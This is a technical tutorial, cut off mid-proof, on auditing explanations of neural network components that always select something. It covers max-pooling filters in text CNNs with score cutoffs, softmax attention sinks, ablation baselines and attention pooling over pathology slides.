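# Auditing explanations of neural network components that must always select something

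## How a component that must choose can mislead an explanation

Many neural networks contain components that pick from a set of candidates. They may pick the strongest phrase in a review, the earlier words that bear on the current one, or the sub-network that will process a word. People trying to explain a network's output often treat these picks as the reasons for it. This works when a component picked something because it mattered, but many of these components must pick something on every input, so a pick may mean nothing.

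*Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) gives an example from a small classifier for product reviews. The classifier has ten detectors, each of which picks out the phrase in a review that it matches best. Six of them count towards a negative verdict. On a review saying that the product fits perfectly, is well made and looks nice, each of these six still returned a phrase, and the phrases included "fits perfectly" and "very well". Listing the returned phrases as the network's evidence would therefore present praise as evidence for a negative verdict.

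### Components that cannot abstain

A *forced selector* is a component that must return a choice, or distribute a fixed total weight, for every input, even when nothing in the input is relevant. Suppose it gives scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ to $n$ candidates. Such components commonly use one of three rules to turn these scores into a choice.

- Max pooling, the rule in the review classifier, keeps the single highest-scoring candidate, $i^* = \arg\max_i s_i$. Every list of numbers has a maximum, so there is always a winner.
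- Softmax, the usual rule in attention, spreads weight over all the candidates: $a_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_l e^{s_l}$. Every $a_i$ is above zero and $\sum_i a_i = 1$.
- Top-$k$ selection keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ highest-scoring candidates, with $|S| = k$ however low those scores are. Mixture-of-experts models use it to decide which of many parallel sub-networks run on a given word.

Adding the same constant $c$ to every score changes none of these choices, because the order of the candidates stays the same and the factor $e^c$ cancels in the softmax. All three rules depend only on how the candidates compare with each other, not on whether the best one is any good. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of one consequence. When nothing in the context is relevant, attention weights still have to add up to one, and the surplus tends to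 go to a few tokens (words or pieces of words) that carry little content.

A forced selector lacks a *null option*, a way to choose nothing. Designers can build one in, and training sometimes produces one. The line between selectors that have a null option and those that don't is not always sharp. In the review classifier, a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, follows the max pooling, so detector $j$ outputs $p_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(\max_i F_{ij})$, where $F_{ij}$ is its score for phrase $i$. A detector outputs zero if its best phrase scores below zero, and a small positive number if that phrase scores barely above zero. In both cases, an explanation can still print the winning phrase.

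### Where the score drops out

An *attribution* gives each input or internal part a number that is meant to state its share in an output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it as a vector $\phi(f, x)$ with one entry for each feature of the input $x$ to a model $f$. Many methods make the entries add up to the difference between the model's output on $x$ and its output on some reference input $x'$:

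$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Sarpong and Commey's main claim is that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and the choice of $x'$ is one of them. A heatmap displays the attribution scores as colours. Looser practices, such as printing the phrases that max pooling selected or drawing a map of attention weights, serve the same purpose.

A forced selector scores its candidates, compares them and returns a winner. The error enters when the explanation records which item won but omits how well it scored and whether the selector could have returned nothing. In the review classifier, a list of winning phrases therefore leaves out the information that the final layer uses. As Jacovi and colleagues point out, that layer receives only the detectors' scores for the phrases, not the phrases themselves.

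Rescaling can completely erase the difference between two sets of scores. Suppose five items have evenly spaced scores from 0.1 to 0.3, and five others have evenly spaced scores from 0.1 to 5.0. Subtracting each set's minimum and dividing by its range turns both sets into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

| Item | Weak set: score | Rescaled | Softmax weight | Strong set: score | Rescaled | Softmax weight |
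| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.100 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.325 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.550 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 3.775 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 5.000 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Item 5 has the highest score in both sets. The two rescaled columns are identical, so the two heatmaps would be too, even though item 5's original score was almost seventeen times as high in the strong set.

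The softmax weights keep more of the difference, 0.22 against 0.71, but they lose the overall level of the scores. Raising all five weak scores by 4.7, so that they run from 4.8 to 5.0, leaves the weights unchanged. A flat row of attention weights can therefore come from five items that all score high or from five that all score low. No colour scale can separate the two cases, because softmax removes the level before anyone draws the map.

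Rescaling of this kind is common. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares attribution methods for image models. The methods' raw values are on very different scales, so the protocol takes the absolute value of every heatmap and maps it to the range from 0 to 1. This works for showing where in an image a method assigns relevance, but it removes sign and size, which an auditor of forced selectors needs.

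Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, ran into the same problem with pictures of damaged barley grains. When they drew each heatmap separately, every peak got the same shade, even where the magnitudes differed greatly. They fixed this by using one shared scale for a whole set of explanations from the same method, with the 99th percentile in place of the maximum so that a few outliers don't set the range. Sarpong and Commey, in their reporting checklist, ask authors to state whether they normalised, clipped, thresholded or took absolute values before display. Both measures take little effort, but an auditor still needs a cutoff estimated from data to judge whether 0.3 is a low score for this particular component.

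### Heads, value vectors and ablation

Softmax attention belongs to the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer holds one vector per token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer adds to what is already there,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately.

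Attention consists of several *heads* that run in parallel. At token $i$, a head gives every token $j$ within its reach an attention weight $A_{ij}$, and these weights must sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is the *value vector* that token $j$ passes on. Value vectors have no such constraint and can be close to zero. A head can therefore learn a null option, in which it puts nearly all its weight on a token with a near-zero value vector and adds almost nothing to the residual stream. An attention map shows only the weights, so that token looks like the most important one in the text.

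To find out whether a part matters, researchers remove it or replace it and see what changes in the output. This is *ablation*, and it is less clean than it sounds, because a component's output has no natural "off" value. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) lists three common stand-ins: zero, the component's average output over many inputs, and its output on some other input. They remove different things. Split the output into its average and the part that varies with the input:

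$$h(x) = \bar{h} + \big(h(x) - \bar{h}\big).$$

Replacing the output with zero removes both $\bar{h}$ and the part specific to this input. Replacing it with the average removes only the input-specific part. A swap keeps $\bar{h}$ and replaces the input-specific part with another input's. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablations, notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a model, and then repeats the ablations with averages.

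The choice of stand-in matters more when more components are replaced. In *Through the Looking Glass*, all three stand-ins gave results within seven points of each other when they replaced only the components that an interpretability tool had marked as necessary for a prediction. When the researchers kept only those components and replaced everything else, 33 percent of predictions survived with zeros and 3 percent with swaps. The higher figure for zeros is misleading, because zeros also removed the components that had been pushing against the predicted answer.

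### Two questions about a choice

We can separate three kinds of choice by asking whether removing the choice changes the output and whether the choice's effect depends on the input's content.

| Kind of choice | Removing it changes the output | Its effect depends on the input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental | no | nothing to depend on it |
| Structural | yes | no |
| Informative | yes | yes |

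The word "accidental" comes from Jacovi and colleagues, who classify selections by score. They call a selection *deliberate* if the item won because it scored high, and *accidental* if it won with a low score because nothing else scored higher. A deliberate selection is normally informative, unless the item scores high on every input. This is often the case for a *structural selection*, which the model needs in order to work but which is much the same whatever the input.

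Components that fail the first question are common. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) zeroed attention heads in 14 language models, choosing which heads to zero separately for each input. On average, they could zero more than 12 percent of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1 percent of the original model's. The size of a head's output predicted whether it could be zeroed better than its attention weights did. Each of those heads had still distributed a full unit of attention weight across the input. However, accuracy is a coarse measure, and a head that doesn't affect exam answers may still matter for other outputs.

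The clearest numbers for the structural pattern come from single activations rather than from choices. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a handful of activations in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the rest and draw attention to the tokens that carry them. Setting four of these activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95 to 36.75 percent, while setting them to their average over other texts left it at 68.94 percent. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these activations, but the same values work whatever the text is about.

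That result doesn't hold for every model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on more models and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, zeroing the activations raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.07 to 6,249, while replacing them with their averages left it at 9.07. For Phi-4, zeroing raised it only from 6.08 to 6.23. They found no clear indicator of which models would break, so an auditor has to run the test on the model being audited.

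For informative choices, the useful comparison is between a swap and a deletion of the same component. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, measure both on one scale. With $Y$ the score gap between the right answer and a wrong one, and $Y'$ the same gap after the intervention, they compute

$$ST = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y')^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \delta = ST_{\text{swap}} - ST_{\text{zero}}.$$

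A positive $\delta$ means that wrong content does more damage than no content, so the component carries something specific to the input. A negative $\delta$ means that having no content does more damage, which suggests that the component plays a structural role. The sign applies only to the task and the method of choosing the other inputs used to measure it.

One of Guo and colleagues' cases shows the risk of relying on deletion alone. They gave the language model GPT-2 small a prompt asking who owns Yahoo! Tech. When they replaced the output of the first feed-forward block with its output on a prompt about the Cologne Carnival, the right answer fell from first place to 95th. Across their set of factual prompts, zero ablation ranked that block ninth of 24 components, while the swap-based measure ranked it first. An auditor who used only zero ablation would have underrated a block that carries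 a good deal of content.

A model may need a choice that one of its components is forced to make, so treating every forced choice as useless is also a mistake. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) studies a toy task in which a model must output the average of the ordinary tokens so far, including the current one, when it meets a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly must, with high probability, put nearly all its attention weight on the beginning-of-sequence marker at every position without a trigger. If weight fell on ordinary tokens at those positions, their value vectors would have to be close to zero to keep the output near zero, but the model needs the same value vectors to produce the average at a trigger. ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to one, can solve the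 task exactly with no weight on the marker. The softmax model therefore attends to the marker because its weights must add up to one, and it can't do the task otherwise.

This complicates the first question, because "removing the choice" can mean erasing what the chosen token contributes or preventing the component from choosing it. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, tested image models in which some heads put most of their weight on a token with a value vector near zero. Setting that vector to exactly zero changed little. Blocking attention to the token, which forced the weight elsewhere, was substantially more disruptive, so these heads relied more on being able to choose the token than on its content. In other heads with the same kind of attention map, the favoured token passed a sizeable vector to all the others. Zeroing that vector did damage,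 but replacing it with the equivalent vector from a different image did much less, so the choice plays a structural role that depends little on the particular image.

An attention map would show the favoured token as a reason in both groups of heads, and a list of winning phrases shows "fits perfectly" as a reason in the negative detectors. For each such entry, the auditor asks whether it would still be reported as a reason if the component could have selected nothing.

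## Checking max pooling with a score threshold

Jacovi and colleagues bring the scores back into explanations of the review classifier by giving each detector a cutoff. The explanation includes only the winning phrases that score at or above their detector's cutoff.

They call the detectors filters. The classifier turns each word into a vector of 50 numbers and joins the vectors of $\ell$ neighbouring words into one long vector $u_i$, with $\ell$ between 2 and 4. Filter $f_j$ is a vector of the same length, and its score for a phrase is the inner product of the two:

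$$F_{ij} = \langle u_i, f_j \rangle.$$

Max pooling and the ReLU then reduce a text of any length to a vector $p$ with one pooled score $p_j$ per filter. The final layer turns $p$ into class probabilities, $o = \mathrm{softmax}(Wp)$. The weight $W_{kj}$ determines how much filter $j$ adds to the score of class $k$.

### Setting the cutoff

The procedure has five steps.

1. Assign each filter to the class it raises most, $c_j = \arg\max_k W_{kj}$.
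2. Run the classifier on many texts. For each text $d$, record the filter's pooled score $p_j^{(d)}$ and the class $c^{(d)}$ that the network predicted.
3. For any candidate cutoff $t$, compute the *purity*, which is the share of texts scoring at least $t$ for which the network predicted the filter's own class:

$$\mathrm{purity}(j,t) = \frac{\big|\{d : p_j^{(d)} \ge t \text{ and } c^{(d)} = c_j\}\big|}{\big|\{d : p_j^{(d)} \ge t\}\big|}.$$

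4. Set $t_j$ to the lowest cutoff with a purity of at least 0.75.
5. Replace the ReLU with a function that leaves scores of $t_j$ or more unchanged and turns everything lower into zero.

Suppose a negative filter's pooled scores on eight reviews are 6.0, 5.1, 4.0, 3.2, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.8, and the network called the first, second, fourth and sixth of these reviews negative. A cutoff of 4.0 has a purity of 2/3. Lowering it to 3.2 brings in another negative review and raises the purity to 3/4. Every cutoff below that falls short of 0.75, so $t_j = 3.2$. (Purity can go up as well as down when the cutoff drops, so a search that starts at the top and stops at the first failure would get this wrong.)

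The fifth step also tests the method. If the network doesn't need the information in low scores, zeroing them should not reduce accuracy. On a set of 10,000 short movie reviews, the cutoffs removed about 44 percent of the pooled scores (the paper's introduction gives 40 percent), and accuracy rose slightly. Jacovi and colleagues saw similar results on reviews of electronic products. One filter in the movie-review model lost 99.99 percent of its activations without any loss in performance. Without the cutoff, an explanation would have included a phrase from that filter for nearly every review.

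### Ten filters on one review

A filter's score for a phrase is the sum of one score per word, because the inner product splits by word position. Jacovi and colleagues print these word scores for the review that praises a product's fit and finish. Adding up the word scores in each winning phrase gives that phrase's score, apart from any constant the filter adds to every phrase.

| Filter | Class | Winning phrase | Word scores | Sum |
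| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | positive | (padding) (padding) my | 0.70, 1.65, 0.16 | 2.51 |
| 1 | positive | . very well | 0.98, 2.17, 2.63 | 5.78 |
| 2 | negative | (padding) my (unknown word) | 1.31, −0.07, 0.21 | 1.45 |
| 3 | negative | (unknown word) fits perfectly | 0.28, 0.61, 0.03 | 0.92 |
| 4 | negative | looking and offers | 0.60, 0.12, 0.50 | 1.22 |
| 5 | negative | good protection (padding) | 0.52, 1.60, −0.01 | 2.11 |
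| 6 | positive | (unknown word) fits perfectly | −0.06, 2.36, 1.82 | 4.12 |
| 7 | negative | fits perfectly . | 1.34, −0.71, 1.47 | 2.10 |
| 8 | negative | . very well | −0.01, 1.97, −0.55 | 1.41 |
| 9 | positive | perfectly . very | 4.13, 0.45, −0.01 | 4.57 |

The phrases selected by the six negative filters scored between 0.92 and 2.11, all below their filters' cutoffs. Three of the positive filters selected phrases that scored between 4.12 and 5.78. Filters 3 and 6 both selected "fits perfectly", with scores of 0.92 and 4.12, so the selection is accidental in filter 3 but appears not to be in filter 6. Filter 0 is a positive filter, but it selected the word "my" preceded by padding, which isn't praise. Accidental selections are easier to miss when they support the correct verdict.

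A second review, in which the reviewer complains that a product "sucked" and didn't work, shows why each filter needs its own cutoff. Filter 5 picked "sucked was not" with a score of 2.89, which passed, while filter 6 picked "work overall a" with a higher score of 3.59, which failed. No single cutoff for all ten filters could give both results. Together, the two reviews show that filter 5's cutoff is above 2.11 and no higher than 2.89.

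### Longer inputs have higher winners

A cutoff fitted on short texts will let too much through on long ones. Suppose nothing in a text is relevant to a filter, and its scores for the $n$ phrases are independent noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each extra phrase is another chance for a high score. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives exact values for the expected highest score, which is 1.54 for 10 phrases and 2.51 for 100. For 1,000 phrases it is about 3.24, by the formula $(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4$ from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

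The chance that the winner passes a cutoff $t$ is $1 - \Phi(t)^n$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a single noise score stays below $t$. The cutoff that noise passes only 5 percent of the time is therefore $t_n = \Phi^{-1}(0.95^{1/n})$.

| Phrases in the text | Expected highest noise score | Chance that noise passes a cutoff of 2.5 | Cutoff that noise passes 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
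| 10 | 1.54 | 6% | 2.57 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 46% | 3.28 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 99.8% | 3.88 |

A cutoff of 2.5 works for a ten-phrase text but is useless for a thousand-phrase one. Conversely, a cutoff of 3.88, set for long texts, would reject a winner that scored 3.0 among ten phrases, although noise reaches that score in a text that short only about 1.3 percent of the time.

Real filter scores are neither independent nor exactly normal. Neighbouring phrases share words, so a text with 100 phrases offers fewer than 100 independent chances of a high score. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives an upper bound on the expected maximum, $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$, that holds for normal scores even when they depend on each other. The bound is 2.1, 3.0 and 3.7 standard deviations for the three lengths. The expected maximum can exceed it if extreme scores are more common than in a normal distribution,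 so the table shows roughly how fast the problem grows but should not be used to set cutoffs. An auditor should group real texts by length and fit a separate cutoff for each group, ideally including some texts that contain nothing relevant.

Some search engines score a document by finding the best-matching document token for each query token and adding up these maxima. *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (Edy, Conti and Macé, 2026) examines how this affects causal models, in which a token's vector depends only on the tokens before it. Adding text to the end of a document leaves the earlier vectors unchanged, so each maximum can only rise or stay the same. In tests on 649 queries and 56,718 passages, a causal model that scored passages this way wrongly retrieved passages much longer than the relevant ones. A causal model that compresses each passage into a single vector showed no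 significant length bias. Models that read in both directions showed a milder bias, mostly with exceptionally long passages.

Replacing the maximum with softmax weights may not fix the problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) replaced softmax weights with the maximum in their detectors of cyberattack requests, because softmax weighting caused too many false alarms on long inputs.

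### Gradients reach only the winner

Many attribution methods work backwards from the output and ask how much it would change if an internal value changed slightly. Let $z = Wp$ be the class scores before the softmax, and let $i^*$ be filter $j$'s winning phrase. Then, as long as the winning score is above zero,

$$\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial F_{ij}} = \begin{cases} W_{kj} & \text{if } i = i^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

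The winner's score doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so if two filters have the same weight, a phrase that won with a score of 0.92 gets the same gradient as one that won with 5.78. Multiplying the gradient by the score gives $W_{kj}\,p_j$, which takes the size of the score into account, so an auditor should prefer this product to the gradient alone.

*Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (Gholizadeh and Zhou, 2021) describes layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the output back through the network one layer at a time. At a max-pooling layer, the input with the highest value receives the whole share. *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) likewise traces each pooled value to the phrase that produced it, and multiplies the value by the final layer's weights. This method keeps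 the size of the score but has no cutoff, so accidental selections stay in the explanation as small entries, and several of these can fall on the same word.

The zeros for the losing phrases can mislead as well. Suppose a review contains the same complaint twice, word for word. The two phrases tie, and most software picks one of them at random, according to *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018). The other copy gets no credit. Blocking the winner changes nothing either, because its twin takes over with the same score. More generally, blocking a winner changes class $k$'s score by

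$$W_{kj}\big(p_j - \max(0, F_{(2)j})\big),$$

where $F_{(2)j}$ is the runner-up's score. *Selection margin* can therefore mean two things, and an auditor should report both. The distance from the winner to the cutoff indicates whether the filter found anything, while the distance from the winner to the runner-up indicates whether this particular phrase was needed.

Max pooling passes gradient only to the winning item, which also affects what the filters learn. *Adaptive pooling operators* notes that scores are essentially random early in training, so the network learns only from whichever item happens to win. Max pooling is still used because it preserves the training signal when few items are informative. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which studies detectors of false statements by language models, compares it with averaging when only $s$ of $T$ items are active. Under the paper's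 assumptions, the squared size of the gradient is larger under max pooling by a factor that grows as $(T/s)^2$. With one informative item among thousands, averaging almost erases the training signal.

### Agreement with the prediction is not cause

Purity measures how often a filter's high scores coincide with the network's prediction, not how much the filter influences it. For example, Step 1 labels a filter negative if its weight is 0.50 for the negative class and 0.49 for the positive class, even though it barely changes the gap between the two class scores. If that filter responds to words that usually appear alongside real complaints, it can still reach a high purity while other filters determine the prediction. Because the final layer is linear, the filter's exact contribution to the gap is easy to calculate as $(W_{\text{neg},j} - W_{\text{pos},j})\,p_j$. Jacovi and colleagues note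 that assigning filters to classes becomes much harder when the layers after the pooling are not linear.

The procedure can also fail when the predicted classes are unbalanced. Every pooled score is at least zero, so at a cutoff of zero the purity is the share of texts that the network assigns to the filter's class. If a network classifies 80 percent of texts as negative, every negative filter has a purity of 0.80 at that cutoff. Its lowest acceptable cutoff is then zero, and the procedure removes nothing. Jacovi and colleagues used evenly split datasets, where this problem doesn't arise. An auditor working with unbalanced data should fit the cutoffs on a sample with equal numbers of each predicted class.

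A purity target of 0.75 worked in their experiments, but it won't necessarily suit other models or datasets. They observe that the more filters a network has, the less any one filter's class agrees with the final decision, because the decision depends on a broader consensus of filters. The same target then discards more phrases. They recommend choosing the target for each model and dataset.

Low scores may also matter together. In the first review, the six negative filters add up to 9.2, more than any single positive filter, and the four positive filters add up to 17.0. If all the weights had the same size, the positive verdict would lead by 7.8 points with the low scores included and by 17.0 without them. The verdict is the same either way, but it could flip on a closer review. The movie-review experiment partly addresses this concern, because it zeroed all the low scores at once and accuracy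 held. But accuracy can hold while some predictions get better and others get worse. To check a single explanation, the auditor should zero all the low scores on that input and measure the change in the class gap. The auditor can then repeat the test with averages in place of zeros. If the gap moves only under zeros, that suggests the low scores have a structural role.

A phrase can get a low score even when the filter responds strongly to its words. For example, one positive filter in the electronics model gives "is extremely useful" a score of 9.5 and "is not useful" only 2.86, because the word "not" contributes −3.4. The explanation then leaves out the second phrase. Jacovi and colleagues therefore look for low-scoring phrases that differ by one word from high-scoring ones, and mark them separately.

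High scores can also be misleading. A positive filter trained on restaurant and business reviews passes two families of phrases, one like "was super intriguing" and one that begins with "go wrong". The second makes sense only because reviewers write "can't go wrong" and the filter's window cuts off "can't". A cutoff removes only low-scoring winners, so meaningless phrases can still pass if they score high enough. In the electronics model, the highest-scoring real phrase for one filter is "still working perfect", with 6.42, while the artificial string "saves delight invaluable" would score about 9.0.

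### Patches on healthy slides

Pathology has a larger version of the review problem. A scanned tissue slide is too big for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into patches. Doctors label only the whole slide, as cancerous or healthy. In *multiple-instance learning*, a network learns from these labels by scoring the patches and pooling the scores. The network still pools the scores for a healthy slide, even though none of its patches are cancerous.

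*Terabyte-scale Deep Multiple Instance Learning for Classification and Localization in Pathology* (2018) took the patch with the highest cancer score from every slide and trained the network on that patch alone. Of its 12,160 slides, 9,736 were healthy, so in four cases out of five the top patch couldn't have been cancerous. Training on these patches is useful because it lowers the scores of the healthy patches that look most suspicious. But as an explanation of a healthy slide, only the score of the top patch is informative, not its location. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) warns that one healthy patch with a high score is enough to make the whole slide a false positive. The length problem therefore applies here too, since a larger slide has more patches that could do this.

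Newer systems mostly replace the maximum with softmax attention over patches. *GCE-MIL* (2026) objects that people reuse the attention weights as evidence, although training optimised them only for classification. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) rescales each slide's scores separately before drawing its heatmaps, so the highest-scoring patch on a healthy slide looks as bright as the highest-scoring patch on a slide with a tumour.

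Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, measured how many highlighted patches differ from healthy tissue. Their classifier gives each patch a raw attention score, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and then applies softmax. No patch can therefore get more than $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of any other, even if the heatmap shows a strong contrast. They selected patches by the raw score, which keeps the absolute level that the later steps remove. They set the cutoff at the 95th percentile of scores for patches from 11 separate healthy slides. Every patch in a slide can score below such a cutoff, so the explanation can select nothing, which the pooling cannot do.

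For each selected patch, they found the three most similar patches in a reference set of 1,009 from other healthy slides, took the most central of the three, and tested whether the selected patch differed from it. An ordinary significance test is invalid here, because the attention score picked the patch out of many and the comparison patch was picked for its resemblance. Their test instead asks how surprising the distance $T$ is among only those outcomes in which the same selections would have occurred:

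$$p = P\big(T \ge t_{\text{observed}} \mid \text{same selections}\big).$$

The full version also fixes the direction of the difference and everything unrelated to it, so only the distance can vary. In a simulation where only the top 0.01 percent of healthy items counted as selected, the ordinary test produced far too many false positives, while the corrected test's false positive rate stayed close to the intended 5 percent.

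They applied the test to 39 slides from CAMELYON16, a public set of lymph-node slides.

| Test slides | Highlighted patches | Share that differed from healthy tissue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 healthy | 297 | 3.7% |
| 9 with large tumours | 1,962 | 57.0% |

On healthy slides, the share of highlighted patches that differed detectably from healthy tissue was about what chance alone would produce at a 5 percent significance level. The classifier highlighted roughly ten patches per healthy slide, and nothing suggests they were more than the highest-scoring normal tissue. On tumour slides, 43 percent of the highlighted patches didn't differ detectably from healthy tissue. That figure depends heavily on the strength of the test. A more conservative correction found differences in only 11.7 percent of the same patches, so we can't conclude that all the patches without a detected difference were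 highlighted by accident. The slides also came from a single medical centre and included only large tumours. The test compares a patch's appearance with healthy tissue, so it doesn't show whether the classifier's output depended on that patch.

Comparing highlighted regions with a doctor's annotations needs a baseline, even though it seems a more direct check. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, tested classifiers on three sets of CT scans of the head, chest and abdomen, with more than 4 million slices. Their baseline ignores the images and always puts a bell-shaped curve of weight on the middle slices. On scans with an injury or disease, it located the affected slices better than the existing pooling methods did, because the middle slices are most likely to show the problem. A learned map can therefore match the annotations fairly well and still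 locate disease less accurately than a fixed curve. Harvey and colleagues beat the fixed curve only after adding a training penalty that pushed the attention weights towards a bell-shaped curve whose centre could vary from scan to scan.

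## Recognising attention heads that have nothing to attend to

Attention weights over tissue patches must sum to one even on a healthy slide, and so must the weights of a language model's attention head at every token. A head with nothing to contribute can still output almost nothing by putting its weight on a token with a near-zero value vector.

An *attention sink* is a token that receives a large share of the attention weight but carries little content. It is usually the first token, which in many models is the *BOS token*, a beginning-of-sequence marker that precedes the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that researchers named the sink while trying to run models efficiently on long streams of text. When they kept only the most recent tokens in memory, perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens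 dropped out. Keeping the first four tokens in memory as well fixed the problem.

### Why the weight goes to a small value vector

A head computes a query, a key and a value from each token. Token $i$'s score for token $j$ is the inner product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, divided by a constant. Softmax turns these scores into weights.

Suppose ten keys have equal scores. Each gets a weight of 0.1, and the head writes the average of the ten value vectors. Now raise one score by 6. Since $e^6 \approx 403$, that token gets $403/(403+9) \approx 0.98$ of the weight, and the other nine share the remaining 0.02. If that token's value vector has length 0.05 and the other nine have length 1, the head's output can have a length of at most 0.07, compared with about 0.9 under equal weights.

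A head could also write nothing if the value vectors cancelled out, but it would then need a different balance of weights for every text. If all the value vectors were small, the head could never write anything. A token's value vector is the same whichever token attends to it, so the head needs a small value vector on a token it never has to read from. The BOS token is suitable because every later token can attend to it, and its vectors are the same in every text since it can attend only to itself.

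Fesser and colleagues prove that a head with concentrated weights has no other option. If token $s$ gets at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, then

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $V_{\max} = 1$, the sink's value vector can be no longer than 0.12. They also trained a single head to reproduce some random vectors and to output zero for others, depending on which side of a fixed plane each vector lay. A head that stayed silent throughout would have failed. In the runs they tested, training settled on a sink with a near-zero value and not on cancellation.

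Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, worked out how training gets there. They trained a one-layer transformer on strings made from 64 characters. Usually the next character depended only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters it was a copy of the character before the trigger. The feed-forward network learned the ordinary predictions and the head learned the copying. Away from the triggers, the head could only make good predictions worse, and two changes then reinforced each other:

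- While the BOS token's value is small, moving weight onto it reduces the harm, so its score rises. In a simplified version of the model, the score grows as $\tfrac{1}{2}\log t$ with training time $t$.
- While the BOS token has most of the weight, anything in its value vector that favours some characters over others distorts the ordinary predictions, so training shrinks it.

Both changes continued well after the model's errors had fallen almost to zero. Guo and colleagues then looked at OLMo-7B, a full-size language model with public training checkpoints. The sink's value shrank there too, and its scores from different tokens converged to nearly the same number. Their check for logarithmic growth was inconclusive.

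The score advantage that a sink needs depends on the length of the text. If the other $n-1$ keys have equal scores, a weight of $w$ requires an advantage of

$$\ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

To get 0.98 of the attention weight, the sink's pre-softmax score must exceed each other key's by about 6 with ten keys and 10.8 with a thousand. If the advantage stayed at 6 with a thousand keys, the sink would get only 0.29 of the weight, and ordinary value vectors would leak into the output.

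### A task that requires a sink

A differently trained model might still manage without a sink. Ran-Milo rules this out for one kind of model, using a toy task in which the model outputs an average at a trigger and zero everywhere else.

Each token in Ran-Milo's task is a vector of at least five numbers. The first three are flags that mark it as the BOS token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The rest are content, drawn at random from a continuous distribution, except that the BOS token's content is zero. With the trigger at position $j$, the required output is

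$$y^{(i)} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j} x^{(k)} & \text{if } i = j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A model's error is the largest distance between its output and the required output, over all positions and all possible inputs. The theorem states that for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, there is an error level $\eta$ below which every single-layer softmax model has a sink, meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the BOS token gets at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention weight at every position without the trigger.

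The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose that models with ever smaller errors $\eta$ still put at least some fixed weight $\gamma$ on an ordinary token at a non-trigger position, for a fixed share of inputs.
2. The output at that position must be almost zero. Adding tokens to a softmax can only lower the weights of those already there, so Ran-Milo can reduce the problem to texts of two or three tokens, where other tokens can't cancel the contribution. The contribution is then at most $4\eta$ long, so the token's value vector is at most $4\eta/\gamma$ long.
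3. Because content is random and continuous, there are two such tokens, $z$ and $z'$, that differ in only one content number, by a fixed amount.
4. Put each of them between the BOS token and a trigger $t$. The required outputs at the trigger are $(z+t)/2$ and $(z'+t)/2$, which also differ by a fixed amount.
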